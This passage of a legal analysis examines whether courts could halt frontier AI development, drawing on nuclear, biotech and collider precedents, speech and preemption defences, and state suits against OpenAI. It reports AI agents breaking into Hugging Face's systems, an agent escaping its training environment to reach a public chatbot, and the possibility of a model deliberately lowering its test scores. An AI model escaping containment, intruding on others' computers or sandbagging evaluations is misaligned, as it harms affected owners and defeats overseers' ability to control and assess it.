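*Winter* seems to exclude too much. A 10% chance of extinction isn't "likely" in the ordinary sense, but it would be unreasonable to ignore it. Judges have sometimes been less rigid about the plaintiff's chance of winning. According to Hall Approved's summary, the Eighth Circuit considered in *Dataphase* (1981) whether that chance must always be better than 50%, and worried that such a rule would defeat even plaintiffs who were strong on every other factor. The same reasoning would support a lower threshold for harm when the harm is extreme, but *Winter* doesn't provide one.

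### How earlier fears of disaster fared

In *Pauling v. McElroy* (1958), the chemist Linus Pauling and others sued the Secretary of Defense to stop nuclear tests in the Pacific, alleging that radioactive fallout would cause cancers and genetic damage around the world, including in people not yet born. No judge assessed the science. The trial judge dismissed the case, and in 1960 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the dismissal, largely because the plaintiffs feared an injury they shared with all of humanity.

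In 1971, the government planned an underground nuclear test called Cannikin, with a yield of nearly five megatons, on the Alaskan island of Amchitka. The Committee for Nuclear Responsibility feared that the test would leak radiation or set off an earthquake and a tsunami. It sued under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects in advance. The committee argued that the government's study had left out the opposing views of responsible scientists.

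The appeals court in Washington thought there was a substantial question about whether the test was legal. It still refused an injunction, because the government said stopping the test would damage national security and the judges felt unable to assess or dispute that claim. The Supreme Court also refused, by four votes to three, on 6 November 1971. The government set off the bomb the same day, and no tsunami followed.

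Only the biotechnology case produced an injunction. Scientists at the University of California wanted to spray crops with bacteria engineered to reduce frost damage, in one of the first deliberate releases of an engineered organism. The activist Jeremy Rifkin's foundation sued in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*. The foundation feared that the bacteria would spread beyond the test site and perhaps affect rainfall, because the natural strain helps ice to form. In 1984 Judge John Sirica blocked the experiment and barred the National Institutes of Health (NIH) from approving similar ones.

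The following year the appeal court upheld the order blocking the trial but struck out the one blocking every similar experiment. NEPA required NIH to consider whether the bacteria might spread, and the court found that it had barely done so. The court did not find that the bacteria were dangerous. The scientists ran their trial in 1987, with no known harm. Rifkin's foundation had therefore delayed it by about three years without proving any danger. But NEPA applies to federal agencies, and no agency has to approve a private company's new AI model. The appeal court's refusal to block every similar experiment also suggests that plaintiffs would struggle to halt a whole industry.

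The most extreme claim came in March 2008, when Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii over the collider, alleging that it might make a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or start a reaction that would turn the planet into an exotic form of matter. The American government relied on a safety review by CERN, the European laboratory that built the collider. The review found "no basis for any concerns".

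In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy*, Gillmor (2008) dismissed the case without deciding who was right about the risk. She concluded that the United States' role was not a "major Federal action" under NEPA, because it had contributed $531 million, less than 10% of the construction cost, and had no vote in how CERN ran the machine. In the Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), three appeal judges upheld the dismissal for a different reason, holding that a speculative fear of future harm was not an injury. They added that an order against the American government would not have stopped CERN, which the plaintiffs had never properly served.

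A group of physicists, including two Nobel laureates, also filed a brief in the appeal. The Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), which represented them, says they wanted to correct the impression that their earlier brief had supported the plaintiffs. If the judges had considered the science, they would have found that almost every qualified expert disagreed with the plaintiffs.

### Judging science that the judge cannot check

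Johnson expected most judges to find a procedural way out of such cases, but he thought they should resist doing so. If judges always decline these cases, a scientific community can decide for itself how much danger to impose on everyone else, but always granting the injunction would let anybody stop research by making a frightening claim about it. He wanted a way for judges to tell serious warnings from frivolous ones without mastering the physics.

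Expert witnesses don't solve the problem, because each side will find its own. Johnson observed that in the collider case they would all be biased, because they feared either for their careers or for their lives. Federal judges can exclude unreliable experts under *Daubert* (1993), partly by considering whether their theories are testable, but testing the black-hole theory would mean running the collider. Judges can also consider whether other scientists generally accept a theory, but the collider plaintiffs were challenging those scientists' judgment.

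Johnson's answer was to examine the people and the process behind a safety assurance. He proposed four lines of inquiry:

- **Unstable theory.** In 1999 physicists said that colliders weren't powerful enough to make black holes. By 2001 theorists had shown that the new one might be. CERN then relied on the idea that any black holes would evaporate, dropped that argument after a leading physicist questioned it, and in 2008 offered another one based on observations of dense stars.
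- **Ordinary mistakes.** Experts miscalculate, and software has bugs. Johnson cited three Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, who point out that an expert's estimate of a risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound.
- **Group pressure.** Particle physicists are a small, close community, and CERN had committed nearly everything to the collider. At a talk on its safety, a senior CERN physicist jokingly reminded his audience that he was holding a laser when he asked who disagreed with him.
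- **Self-interest.** Every author of the two main papers on the black-hole danger had a connection to CERN. Johnson also noted that physicists writing about an earlier collider had regarded a one-in-5,000 risk of destroying the Earth as "comfortable".

The second inquiry can greatly change a risk estimate. Suppose an expert puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the expert's argument is wrong. If it is wrong, the chance of disaster might be one in 10,000. The overall risk is then about one in ten million, roughly a hundred times the expert's estimate.

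Johnson's method relies on what courts do well, such as obtaining internal documents and questioning witnesses about their motives. But it can give a judge reason to trust an assurance less without showing how large the danger is. Most big projects employ committed insiders who share assumptions, so a judge could find reasons for suspicion almost anywhere. Johnson took no position on whether a judge should stop the collider, but he thought the preliminary evidence was unfavorable to CERN. The collider has since run for years without causing a disaster. That doesn't prove the safety papers were sound, but a judge who had acted on his evidence would probably have delayed a safe experiment.

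### What is different about AI?

CERN's scientists insisted that their machine was safe, whereas several people who run AI companies say their technology could end in disaster. These executives have a strong financial interest in reassuring the public, so their warnings are more credible under Johnson's inquiry into bias. That isn't conclusive, because a company can also benefit from a warning if it makes the product seem powerful or encourages rules that burden smaller rivals.

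These statements also have a legal advantage. Courts normally exclude hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered to prove what they assert, but they make an exception for a defendant's own words. The exception applies only against the company whose words they are. Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly" is evidence against Anthropic, but Google can object to its use against Google. The plaintiffs also rely on Elon Musk, who told Fox News in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction", as Boston 25 News reports. SpaceX's AI companies may reply that he wasn't speaking for them at the time.

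A judge still has to decide how much weight to give an executive's estimate. Amodei's is a personal judgment, and nobody has a tested method for calculating such a figure. California judges are supposed to exclude speculation by expert witnesses. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), the state's highest court upheld the exclusion of an expert who had forecast that a small dental-implant company would become a market leader. A professor hired by the nonprofits to estimate the odds of an AI catastrophe could face the same objection. Amodei's figure might be easier to admit as evidence, because the rule about experts isn't aimed at a defendant's own statements.

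A judge also can't put Amodei's 25% directly into Posner's formula. That figure covers every developer over an unspecified period, whereas q covers only the danger that a freeze on five companies would remove before trial. Nor is 25% the nonprofits' chance of winning. If, for illustration, a tenth of Amodei's risk came from models those companies would build before trial, and a freeze would remove a tenth of that, q would be one in 400. If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and the freeze $20 billion, the nonprofits would then need about a 44% chance of winning at trial. If "really, really badly" meant extinction, almost any chance of winning would be enough.

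The usual objection that the odds are tiny is weaker here than it was for the collider, because the risk is far greater than one in a trillion even after two large and arbitrary discounts. The companies would do better to argue that a freeze wouldn't reduce the danger, or that the judge should also weigh the harm a freeze would do to everyone else. Amodei gave a 75% chance that AI goes well, and a judge who accepts his estimate of the danger can hardly ignore that.

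Experts also disagree much more about AI than they did about the collider. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell have warned of extinction, while Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long dismissed such fears. A judge can't treat the danger as a fringe theory or rely on a consensus that it is real. This disagreement might help the nonprofits raise "serious questions", but it doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely before trial.

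The recorded incidents are better evidence than any forecast. OpenAI called its agents' attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot", according to Athrappully, and wrote that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". This is a company's account of something that has already happened, whereas Wagner and Sancho could not point to any accident, and in *Winter* the Navy could say that 40 years of sonar training in the area had produced no documented injury to a marine mammal. A judge could reasonably find that more break-ins are likely. Finding that one of them is likely to become a catastrophe would take a further step, and the incidents so far don't show how often a small failure of control turns into a very large one.

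After Florida asked a judge to limit OpenAI's new models, the company said it had paused training its most capable ones until it had better safeguards, Hindustan Times reported. OpenAI would now find it harder to argue that a short court-ordered pause would be ruinous. It could reply that a pause it chooses would harm it less than one it can't end, and that an order is unnecessary because it has already paused.

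### Should legislatures decide instead?

Many judges would rather leave such questions to elected officials. Gillmor ended her collider ruling by quoting a 1983 Supreme Court opinion that called the political process "the appropriate forum" for policy disagreements. In Pauling's second lawsuit over nuclear tests, the appeals court in Washington declined in 1963 to act as "Guardian Elders" reviewing the political judgments of elected representatives. Law360's *9th Circuit Affirms Lack Of Standing In Youths’ Climate Change Suit* (2026) reports that in June the Ninth Circuit rejected a challenge to orders promoting fossil fuels, partly because judges lacked the constitutional power to grant what the plaintiffs wanted.

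Judges have practical reasons for this reluctance. A judge may have to rule on a preliminary injunction within weeks, relying mostly on written statements from witnesses the two sides have chosen. A patient waiting for a drug that AI might help to discover would have no lawyer in the case. A legislature can hear from many more people and choose among licences, mandatory tests and limits on computing power. It can also change the rules as evidence accumulates, and voters can remove its members if they dislike the result.

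In the nuclear cases, however, judges were deferring to the government's own decision to take the risk, whereas private companies decided to build more capable AI. Congress has not regulated the technology, Boston 25 News reports, though it may do so now that Democrats have won control. A judge who waits for Congress to act would leave the decision to the defendants until then. California's legislature has also authorised judges to enjoin unlawful business practices, so a judge who enjoined AI development after finding it unlawful would be using a power that elected officials granted.

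The argument for leaving matters to legislatures is strongest against a general freeze, which requires someone to decide how much danger society should accept in return for progress. It is much weaker against an order to contain AI agents during tests, because judges have long required people to keep their activities from damaging other people's property.

National security concerns could further weaken the case for a freeze. If the Trump administration told the San Francisco court that a freeze would endanger the country by helping China, its claim would resemble those that prevailed in *Winter* and the Cannikin case. The judge would not have to accept it, particularly from a government that isn't a party to the lawsuit, but judges have seldom been willing to risk rejecting such a warning.

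## What legal defences could defeat an order to stop development?

Judicial abstention is the defence most likely to end the nonprofits' case early, because it lets a California judge decline to settle complicated economic policy through the UCL. Free speech and the limits on a state court's reach would probably narrow an order rather than prevent one. As of December 2026, federal law doesn't block the case because Congress has passed no statute overriding state law on AI. Congress could still pass one before the case is over. The companies can raise all of these defences even if the nonprofits have standing and SB 53 gives the companies no safe harbour.

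### Should elected officials decide?

OpenAI tried the broadest version of this defence in Hawaii, where its first response to Tam Hunt's lawsuit called AI regulation a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to Hunt's article in Scientific American. Under *Baker v. Carr* (1962), a federal court must refuse a case if, among other things, the law offers no workable standard for deciding it, or if the judge would first have to make a policy choice that belongs to another branch of government. The Hawaii judge instead dismissed Hunt's first complaint for lack of standing.

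The most similar rulings come from climate lawsuits, and they conflict. In September 2009, a federal judge in northern California dismissed a nuisance claim against oil and power companies by Kivalina, an Alaskan village losing its land to erosion. The judge thought she would have to decide what level of emissions was acceptable and who should pay for climate change. Nine days earlier, the federal appeals court in New York had let several states pursue a similar claim, reasoning that judges had long known how to decide nuisance cases.

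Hunt replied that he wasn't comfortable leaving such decisions to "this president or this Congress", but that is a political reason and doesn't address the legal argument. The November plaintiffs have a better answer, because the federal doctrine mainly protects Congress and the president from federal judges, and they are asking a state judge to apply a state statute. California has its own version of the doctrine, but its courts seldom use it to refuse an ordinary statutory claim.

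California's case law on abstention would give the companies a stronger defence. In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), a doctors' group went bankrupt, and a hospital district challenged an insurer's practice of paying the group a fixed sum per patient. An appeals court refused to consider the UCL claim because a judge would have had to work out how to finance health care. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), patients alleged that nursing homes provided less than the 3.2 hours of daily nursing that state law required. Another appeals court abstained, partly because a state department already policed staffing and a judge would have struggled to monitor it. Both cases ended at the demurrer stage, before anyone had to produce evidence.

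A development freeze raises similar problems, because a judge would have to decide how much AI progress is worth the danger and then supervise five companies for years. The companies can also argue that better-equipped authorities are already acting. Bonta is suing OpenAI, and in October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny, citing Axios. But California has no agency that decides how capable a model may be, so abstaining would not leave that decision to a regulator.

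The nonprofits' best precedent is *Arce v. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan* (2010), a case against an insurer that refused to cover therapy for autistic children. The trial judge abstained, but the appeals court reversed, reasoning that deciding whether the insurer had broken a statute was ordinary judicial work. *Arce* helps with the hacking claim, since a judge can decide whether a company's agents unlawfully entered someone's computer without setting AI policy. It fits the AGI claim poorly because, although nuisance law asks judges to weigh an activity's harm against its usefulness, they normally do that for one factory or airport, not for a technology that much of the economy is adopting.

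Abstention is discretionary, so a judge could refuse to consider a freeze but keep the part of the case about escaping agents. The November elections might encourage the judge to wait for Congress. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. They also say it is still unclear how Congress will respond.

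### Is building a model a form of speech?

The First Amendment restricts judges as well as legislatures, so an injunction that limits speech has to satisfy it. The companies can argue that models produce text, that people have a right to read it, and that banning the production of speech is as effective as banning the speech itself. The Ninth Circuit accepted the last point in *Anderson v. City of Hermosa Beach* (2010), where it struck down a ban on tattoo parlours because the process of tattooing was inseparable from the tattoo.

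The best-known ruling on AI is less favourable to the companies. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a wrongful-death suit against the maker of Character.AI, the company argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She said the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as expression.

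Conway left the question open, and a Florida trial judge's doubts don't bind courts in San Francisco. But the nonprofits don't really need her to be right. The order they seek would leave existing models available, so the public would keep access to everything today's chatbots can produce. Training a new model also happens inside a data centre, before the public has received any output from it.

Two older Supreme Court nuisance cases help distinguish orders that target speech from orders that target conduct. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Court stopped the state from using a nuisance statute to shut down a newspaper because of what it published. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), it let New York close an adult bookshop as a nuisance because customers were using the premises for prostitution, not because of the books it sold. An order based on AI agents breaking into computers resembles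 the bookshop case. An order based on a model's ability to explain how to make a pathogen is closer to the newspaper case, because the danger lies in what the model tells people.

The speech argument is stronger for a company that lets anyone download its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), the California Supreme Court accepted that computer code is speech, but it still allowed an injunction against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, if the program revealed trade secrets, because the order was not aimed at anyone's message. Such an injunction must burden no more speech than necessary to serve a significant public interest. A judge applying that test to an order to stop development would probably ask whether stricter containment would be enough. If it would, the defence would narrow the order but not end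 the case.

A free speech defence could end the case early only through California's anti-SLAPP statute, which lets a defendant ask a judge to strike a claim that arises from protected speech. The motion would be a serious threat to a small nonprofit, because it normally halts discovery and a plaintiff who loses it pays the defendant's legal fees. But the statute exempts many lawsuits brought solely in the public interest. The four nonprofits have a good claim to the exemption because they seek no money and no benefit that the public wouldn't share.

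### What *xAI v. Bonta* could change

The main First Amendment case about AI regulation concerns AB 2013, California's law on summaries of training data, which is much milder than an order to stop development. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*. The company argued that the law compelled it to speak, took its trade secrets without compensation, and was too vague.

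The case depends largely on how closely a judge must examine the law. xAI wanted strict scrutiny, which few laws survive because the state must show that it chose the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires only a substantial interest and a law that reasonably fits it. PPC Land, a news site about digital marketing, reports that he also found xAI's description of its supposed trade secrets too general. He refused to block the law because xAI had not shown it was likely to win, but the law firm Jones Walker pointed out that he did not rule that the law was constitutional.

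On appeal, LASST's amicus brief asked for a still more lenient test, from *Zauderer* (1985). That test lets a state require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its product if the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. The brief compared the summaries to ingredient labels and, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, argued that xAI had already complied without apparent harm to its business. Two of the November plaintiffs, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, joined the brief. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization, also supported transparency laws in its own brief, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

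The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that the court had not ruled by 28 November.

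LASST says the ruling will directly affect the AI transparency laws SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also expects the choice of test to matter well beyond AB 2013. If the Ninth Circuit adopts the *Zauderer* test, states in its territory will find it much easier to defend rules that require developers to disclose plain facts, such as whether a safety incident occurred. If the court demands strict scrutiny, developers could challenge even modest reporting duties with a good chance of success. New York and Illinois are outside the Ninth Circuit, so judges there could disagree.

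A win for California would not necessarily protect every part of SB 53. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation, because the law required them to give opinions on controversial subjects. Unlike the source of a model's training data, which is a fact, a developer's assessment of the chance that its model will help cause a catastrophe is partly an opinion, so the companies could argue that *Zauderer* doesn't cover it.

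This matters more for the milder orders a judge might prefer to halting development, such as one requiring a company to publicly report every escape from its test systems. It will not settle whether a judge may stop a company from building a model.

### Can federal law override the case?

Federal law can displace state law if Congress says so, if Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for the states, or if the two conflict. So far none of these has happened for frontier AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. When the idea returned that autumn, 36 attorneys general opposed it, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Pushes Back on Potential State AI Law Ban*.

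The Trump administration has tried to get a similar result without a statute. Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC sought comment on a policy statement saying federal regulation implicitly preempts conflicting state laws like Colorado's AI Act. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

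EPIC is right at least about the executive order, because a president can direct government lawyers but cannot repeal a state statute. An agency's rules can preempt state law if Congress gave the agency the necessary power, but a policy statement isn't a binding rule. September's voluntary accord with the White House doesn't help the companies much either. EconoTimes reported that it calls for outside safety checks but sets no mandatory timetable or penalty.

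The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would have little effect on the November case. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on these developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve state laws that apply to everyone, which should include the UCL and the nuisance statute. On 19 November, one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, released a revised outline that would also let states keep rules stricter than the federal ones.

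A clause in a federal statute preserving state law doesn't guarantee that a state lawsuit survives. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal car-safety law preserved ordinary injury claims, but the Supreme Court still blocked a claim that Honda should have installed an airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among safety devices, and the lawsuit would have removed that choice. If Congress enacted a law letting developers train powerful models under specified safeguards, they could argue that an order to stop development conflicts with it in the same way. They could raise this defence even if the law passed after the lawsuit began, because an injunction governs future conduct and a judge has to apply the law in force when granting it.

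The case for a national rule is more persuasive against a court-ordered freeze than against most state laws, but it is a case for Congress to pass a law. A judge can't enforce a law that Congress hasn't passed. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, complains that companies have to follow inconsistent rules in different states, and a San Francisco judge halting an entire industry would be an extreme example. Even Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator who opposes broad preemption, wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

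### What the climate cases mean for AI

The Supreme Court has rejected one attempt to restrain an industry through nuisance law. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), several states, New York City and three land trusts asked for a court order capping carbon dioxide emissions from five power companies and lowering the cap each year. They relied on federal common law, which federal judges develop themselves. The Court held unanimously that the Clean Air Act had displaced any such claim, because Congress had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the authority to decide whether and how to limit emissions. The Act displaced these claims even if the EPA had not yet set any limits.

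Justice Ginsburg's opinion also explained why an expert agency is better than a judge at setting limits for an industry, and the AI companies will quote that part. But the holding doesn't apply to the nonprofits' lawsuits, because Congress has not given any agency the job of limiting AI capabilities and the nonprofits rely on state-law claims, which the Court expressly did not decide.

The Court may now use *Suncor v. Boulder County* to answer the question it postponed. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor in 2018 under state nuisance law and other theories. Colorado's Supreme Court voted five to two in May 2025 to let the case continue. Colorado Politics (2025) reported that Justice Richard Gabriel rejected the argument that a large damages award amounts to regulation, because that reasoning could eliminate many traditional state claims. According to the Climate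 Litigation Database, the dissenters thought that federal control of foreign affairs ruled out the international part of Boulder's claims.

According to KSUT's *SCOTUS hears arguments on whether Colorado or federal court should hear Boulder* (2026), the US Supreme Court heard the companies' appeal on 5 October 2026 and will probably not decide it before spring 2027. The Trump administration supported the companies. Several justices doubted that the case was ready for their review, so the Court may send it back without answering the larger question.

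If the Court answers the question, its reasoning will matter more to AI plaintiffs than who wins. A ruling for the oil companies based on the Clean Air Act would have little effect on AI, which has no equivalent statute. National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder County* explains that the companies also argued that the Constitution stops a state from applying its law to a problem that extends far beyond its borders. A ruling on that ground could be very damaging to AI plaintiffs, since a global catastrophe would extend far beyond any state's borders.

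The nonprofits have a weaker position than Boulder in one respect. Boulder wants money and has not asked a judge to limit oil production, as the law firm Spencer Fane emphasises. Gabriel could therefore say that Colorado wasn't regulating anyone's emissions, but an order to freeze AI development would clearly regulate it.

Location helps the nonprofits, however. In *International Paper v. Ouellette* (1987), landowners in Vermont sued over pollution from a paper mill across the lake in New York. The Supreme Court held that they couldn't use Vermont's nuisance law but could use New York's, because the pollution started there. Boulder is in Vermont's position, but San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, is closer to New York's.

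*Suncor* could also delay the AI case. A New Jersey appeals court has paused the state's climate lawsuit until the Supreme Court rules, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Review of Boulder Case Could Shape the Future of Climate*. New Jersey filed that lawsuit while Matthew Platkin, now the nonprofits' lawyer, was its attorney general.

### Can a California judge stop work in another state?

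Four of the five developers are based in California, so its courts can hear almost any claim against them. SpaceX is based in Texas, and its AI companies could ask to be dismissed from the case unless the nonprofits can connect the claim to what those companies do in California. If the court dismissed them, the freeze would cover only the other four developers, and a direct competitor could continue.

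An injunction binds a person or company and can cover what they do outside the court's territory. In *Steele v. Bulova Watch* (1952), the Supreme Court let a federal judge order a Texan to stop selling counterfeit watches in Mexico. By the same logic, a San Francisco judge could forbid OpenAI from training a model in a Texas data centre.

But the judge can enforce only what the statute covers, and California courts presume that the state's laws don't apply outside its borders. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the California Supreme Court held that the UCL didn't cover unpaid overtime that employees from other states worked outside California, even though Oracle had decided at its California headquarters not to pay it. The AI companies will say that training takes place wherever the computers are. The nonprofits can answer that researchers in California design and launch the training runs,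 which is a much closer connection to the state than a payroll decision.

The Constitution also limits how far a state can control business outside its borders. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit struck down the part of a California law that made sellers living in the state pay artists a 5% royalty on art sold elsewhere. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, though most of the farmers it affected were in other states. An order against offering new models in California would therefore be the easiest to defend. However, it would leave much of the danger in place, because the models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released.

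These objections probably wouldn't defeat the lawsuit, but they could limit a freeze to work done or directed from California. The companies would then have a strong reason to move their researchers to another state.

### Who decides what counts as "more capable"?

The words "more capable" are probably too vague on their own for an injunction. A judge would normally fix that by redrafting the order rather than dismissing the case, but each way of redrafting it has a drawback.

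Computing power is the easiest thing to measure. A judge could forbid training runs above a certain number of operations, the kind of threshold the FRONTIER Act uses to define which developers it covers. An inspector could check the limit before training began. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing power, so a model could stay under the limit and still be more capable than its predecessor.

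Test scores are closer to what the nonprofits care about. Suppose a company's best model in November scored 100 on an agreed set of tests, and repeated runs varied by about three points. A new model that scored 102 might be no better. An order that forbade anything above 105 would avoid most arguments about chance variation, and small improvements couldn't accumulate past that limit because the November baseline would stay fixed. However, nobody can test a model before it exists, so the order would have to make the company test at intervals during training and stop if the score passed 105. Somebody would also have to check that the company, or conceivably the model, wasn't deliberately lowering the scores.

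A judge could also limit the order to specified dangers, such as a model's ability to break into computers without help. A narrower order would be easier to justify under nuisance law and would let the companies keep improving their models in medicine or mathematics. But it might not be technically workable, because a model that gets better at writing software usually gets better at attacking it too.

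Judges have used outside experts to oversee compliance with technical orders. In 2002, a federal judge approved a settlement of the Microsoft antitrust case under which a committee of three software experts with access to the company's source code monitored its compliance. Microsoft had agreed to that arrangement, whereas AI developers would be resisting a freeze they had fought in court.

The penalties for disobedience are also small. California normally caps the fine for contempt at $1,000 for each violation, with up to five days in jail. State prosecutors, but not nonprofits, can seek another $6,000 for each intentional violation of a UCL injunction, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A violation lasting a year would therefore add about $2.2 million, which a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could easily afford, though the prospect of jail would probably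 worry its executives more.

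## What can attorneys general and injured families do that nonprofits cannot?

Attorneys general and injured families can usually establish standing. An attorney general sues under laws that let the state act for the public, so the state doesn't have to show that it lost staff time or money. A family whose child has died has an injury that no defendant will dispute. Both can also ask for money, which the four nonprofits are not seeking. But the states' cases are mostly about children and misleading advertising, and families can sue only after someone has been hurt.

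### Florida's case

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in Highlands County on 1 June, names five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman personally. Four of its ten counts rely on the state's consumer protection law, the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The others allege negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance. Much of the complaint concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, especially teenagers, and violence that the chatbot allegedly encouraged.

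A manufacturer can be liable for defective design if the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. Florida alleges that OpenAI and Altman counted human extinction among the dangers and released ChatGPT anyway. The argument is clever but strained, because warnings about extinction generally concern AI much more powerful than the chatbot Floridians were using.

OpenAI moved the case to federal court on 2 July. It argued that the dispute was federal because one count alleges that OpenAI broke Florida law by violating federal rules on collecting children's data. Florida called the move "preposterous", according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. Judge Aileen Cannon agreed with Florida that the case belonged in state court, as Mealey's' *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported on 10 September. The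 move to federal court delayed the case by about ten weeks.

On 28 September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the state court for a temporary injunction. It would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent third-party safeguards and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*. The order would also require OpenAI to stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and to stop calling it safe.

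Uthmeier relied heavily on statements by people at OpenAI. One was Paul Christiano, who had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board less than three weeks earlier. WUSF's *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026) quotes Christiano's warning of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term, and his view that OpenAI was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. Altman had told the United Nations Security Council that companies shouldn't train models without "an extremely strong case" that people could keep them under control, and Uthmeier invited him to agree to the injunction.

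Florida has two procedural advantages over the nonprofits. Uthmeier argues that a state enforcing its consumer law needs to show only that it is likely to win, not that irreparable harm will follow without an injunction, according to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026). If he is right, the judge would not have to decide how likely a catastrophe is before trial. The judge can also excuse the state from posting a bond, according to Jimerson Firm's *What Is a Temporary Injunction and When Can a Business Get One* (2026). The nonprofits might not be able to afford the bond for a freeze.

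But Florida still has to show that it is likely to win on a claim that justifies this order. In June it asked for specific orders about children's data and misleading statements, and a general ban on the practices it had described. Of those practices, the closest to building new models was offering a dangerous product without adequate safety testing. Florida could prove everything it alleges about teenagers and ChatGPT without showing that OpenAI would break a consumer law by training a model it hadn't released. The order might also have no force outside Florida. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* notes that injunctions under the state's consumer law are "effective throughout the state".

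OpenAI responded publicly that it had already paused training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. It had announced the pause three days before Uthmeier filed, after an agent got out of its training environment and reached a public chatbot. Pusateri added that the company wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". Florida's order would indeed leave OpenAI's competitors free to continue, but Florida wants somebody other than OpenAI to decide when the safeguards are good enough.

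The judge does not seem to have ruled by early December. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) still lists the September motion as the latest event in the case.

### Eight more states

On 14 October, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). Seven are Republicans, from Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, and the eighth is Kris Mayes of Arizona, a Democrat. Like Florida, they rely on consumer protection and public nuisance law. They want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties, damages, and the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed, according to *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (Geo.tv, 2026). They also want a judge to bar OpenAI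 from building self-improving models, with an exception if the company can ensure that such models share human values.

Some of the states' language is as dramatic as the nonprofits'. West Virginia alleges "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*. But the state's attorney general, JB McCuskey, said the lawsuits were not meant to impede AI's advance, HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026) reports. His statement is hard to reconcile with a ban on self-improving models, which suggests that the ban is not the states' main objective. Kris Kobach of Kansas said they sued because most of the more than 150 bills before Congress had not received even a committee vote.

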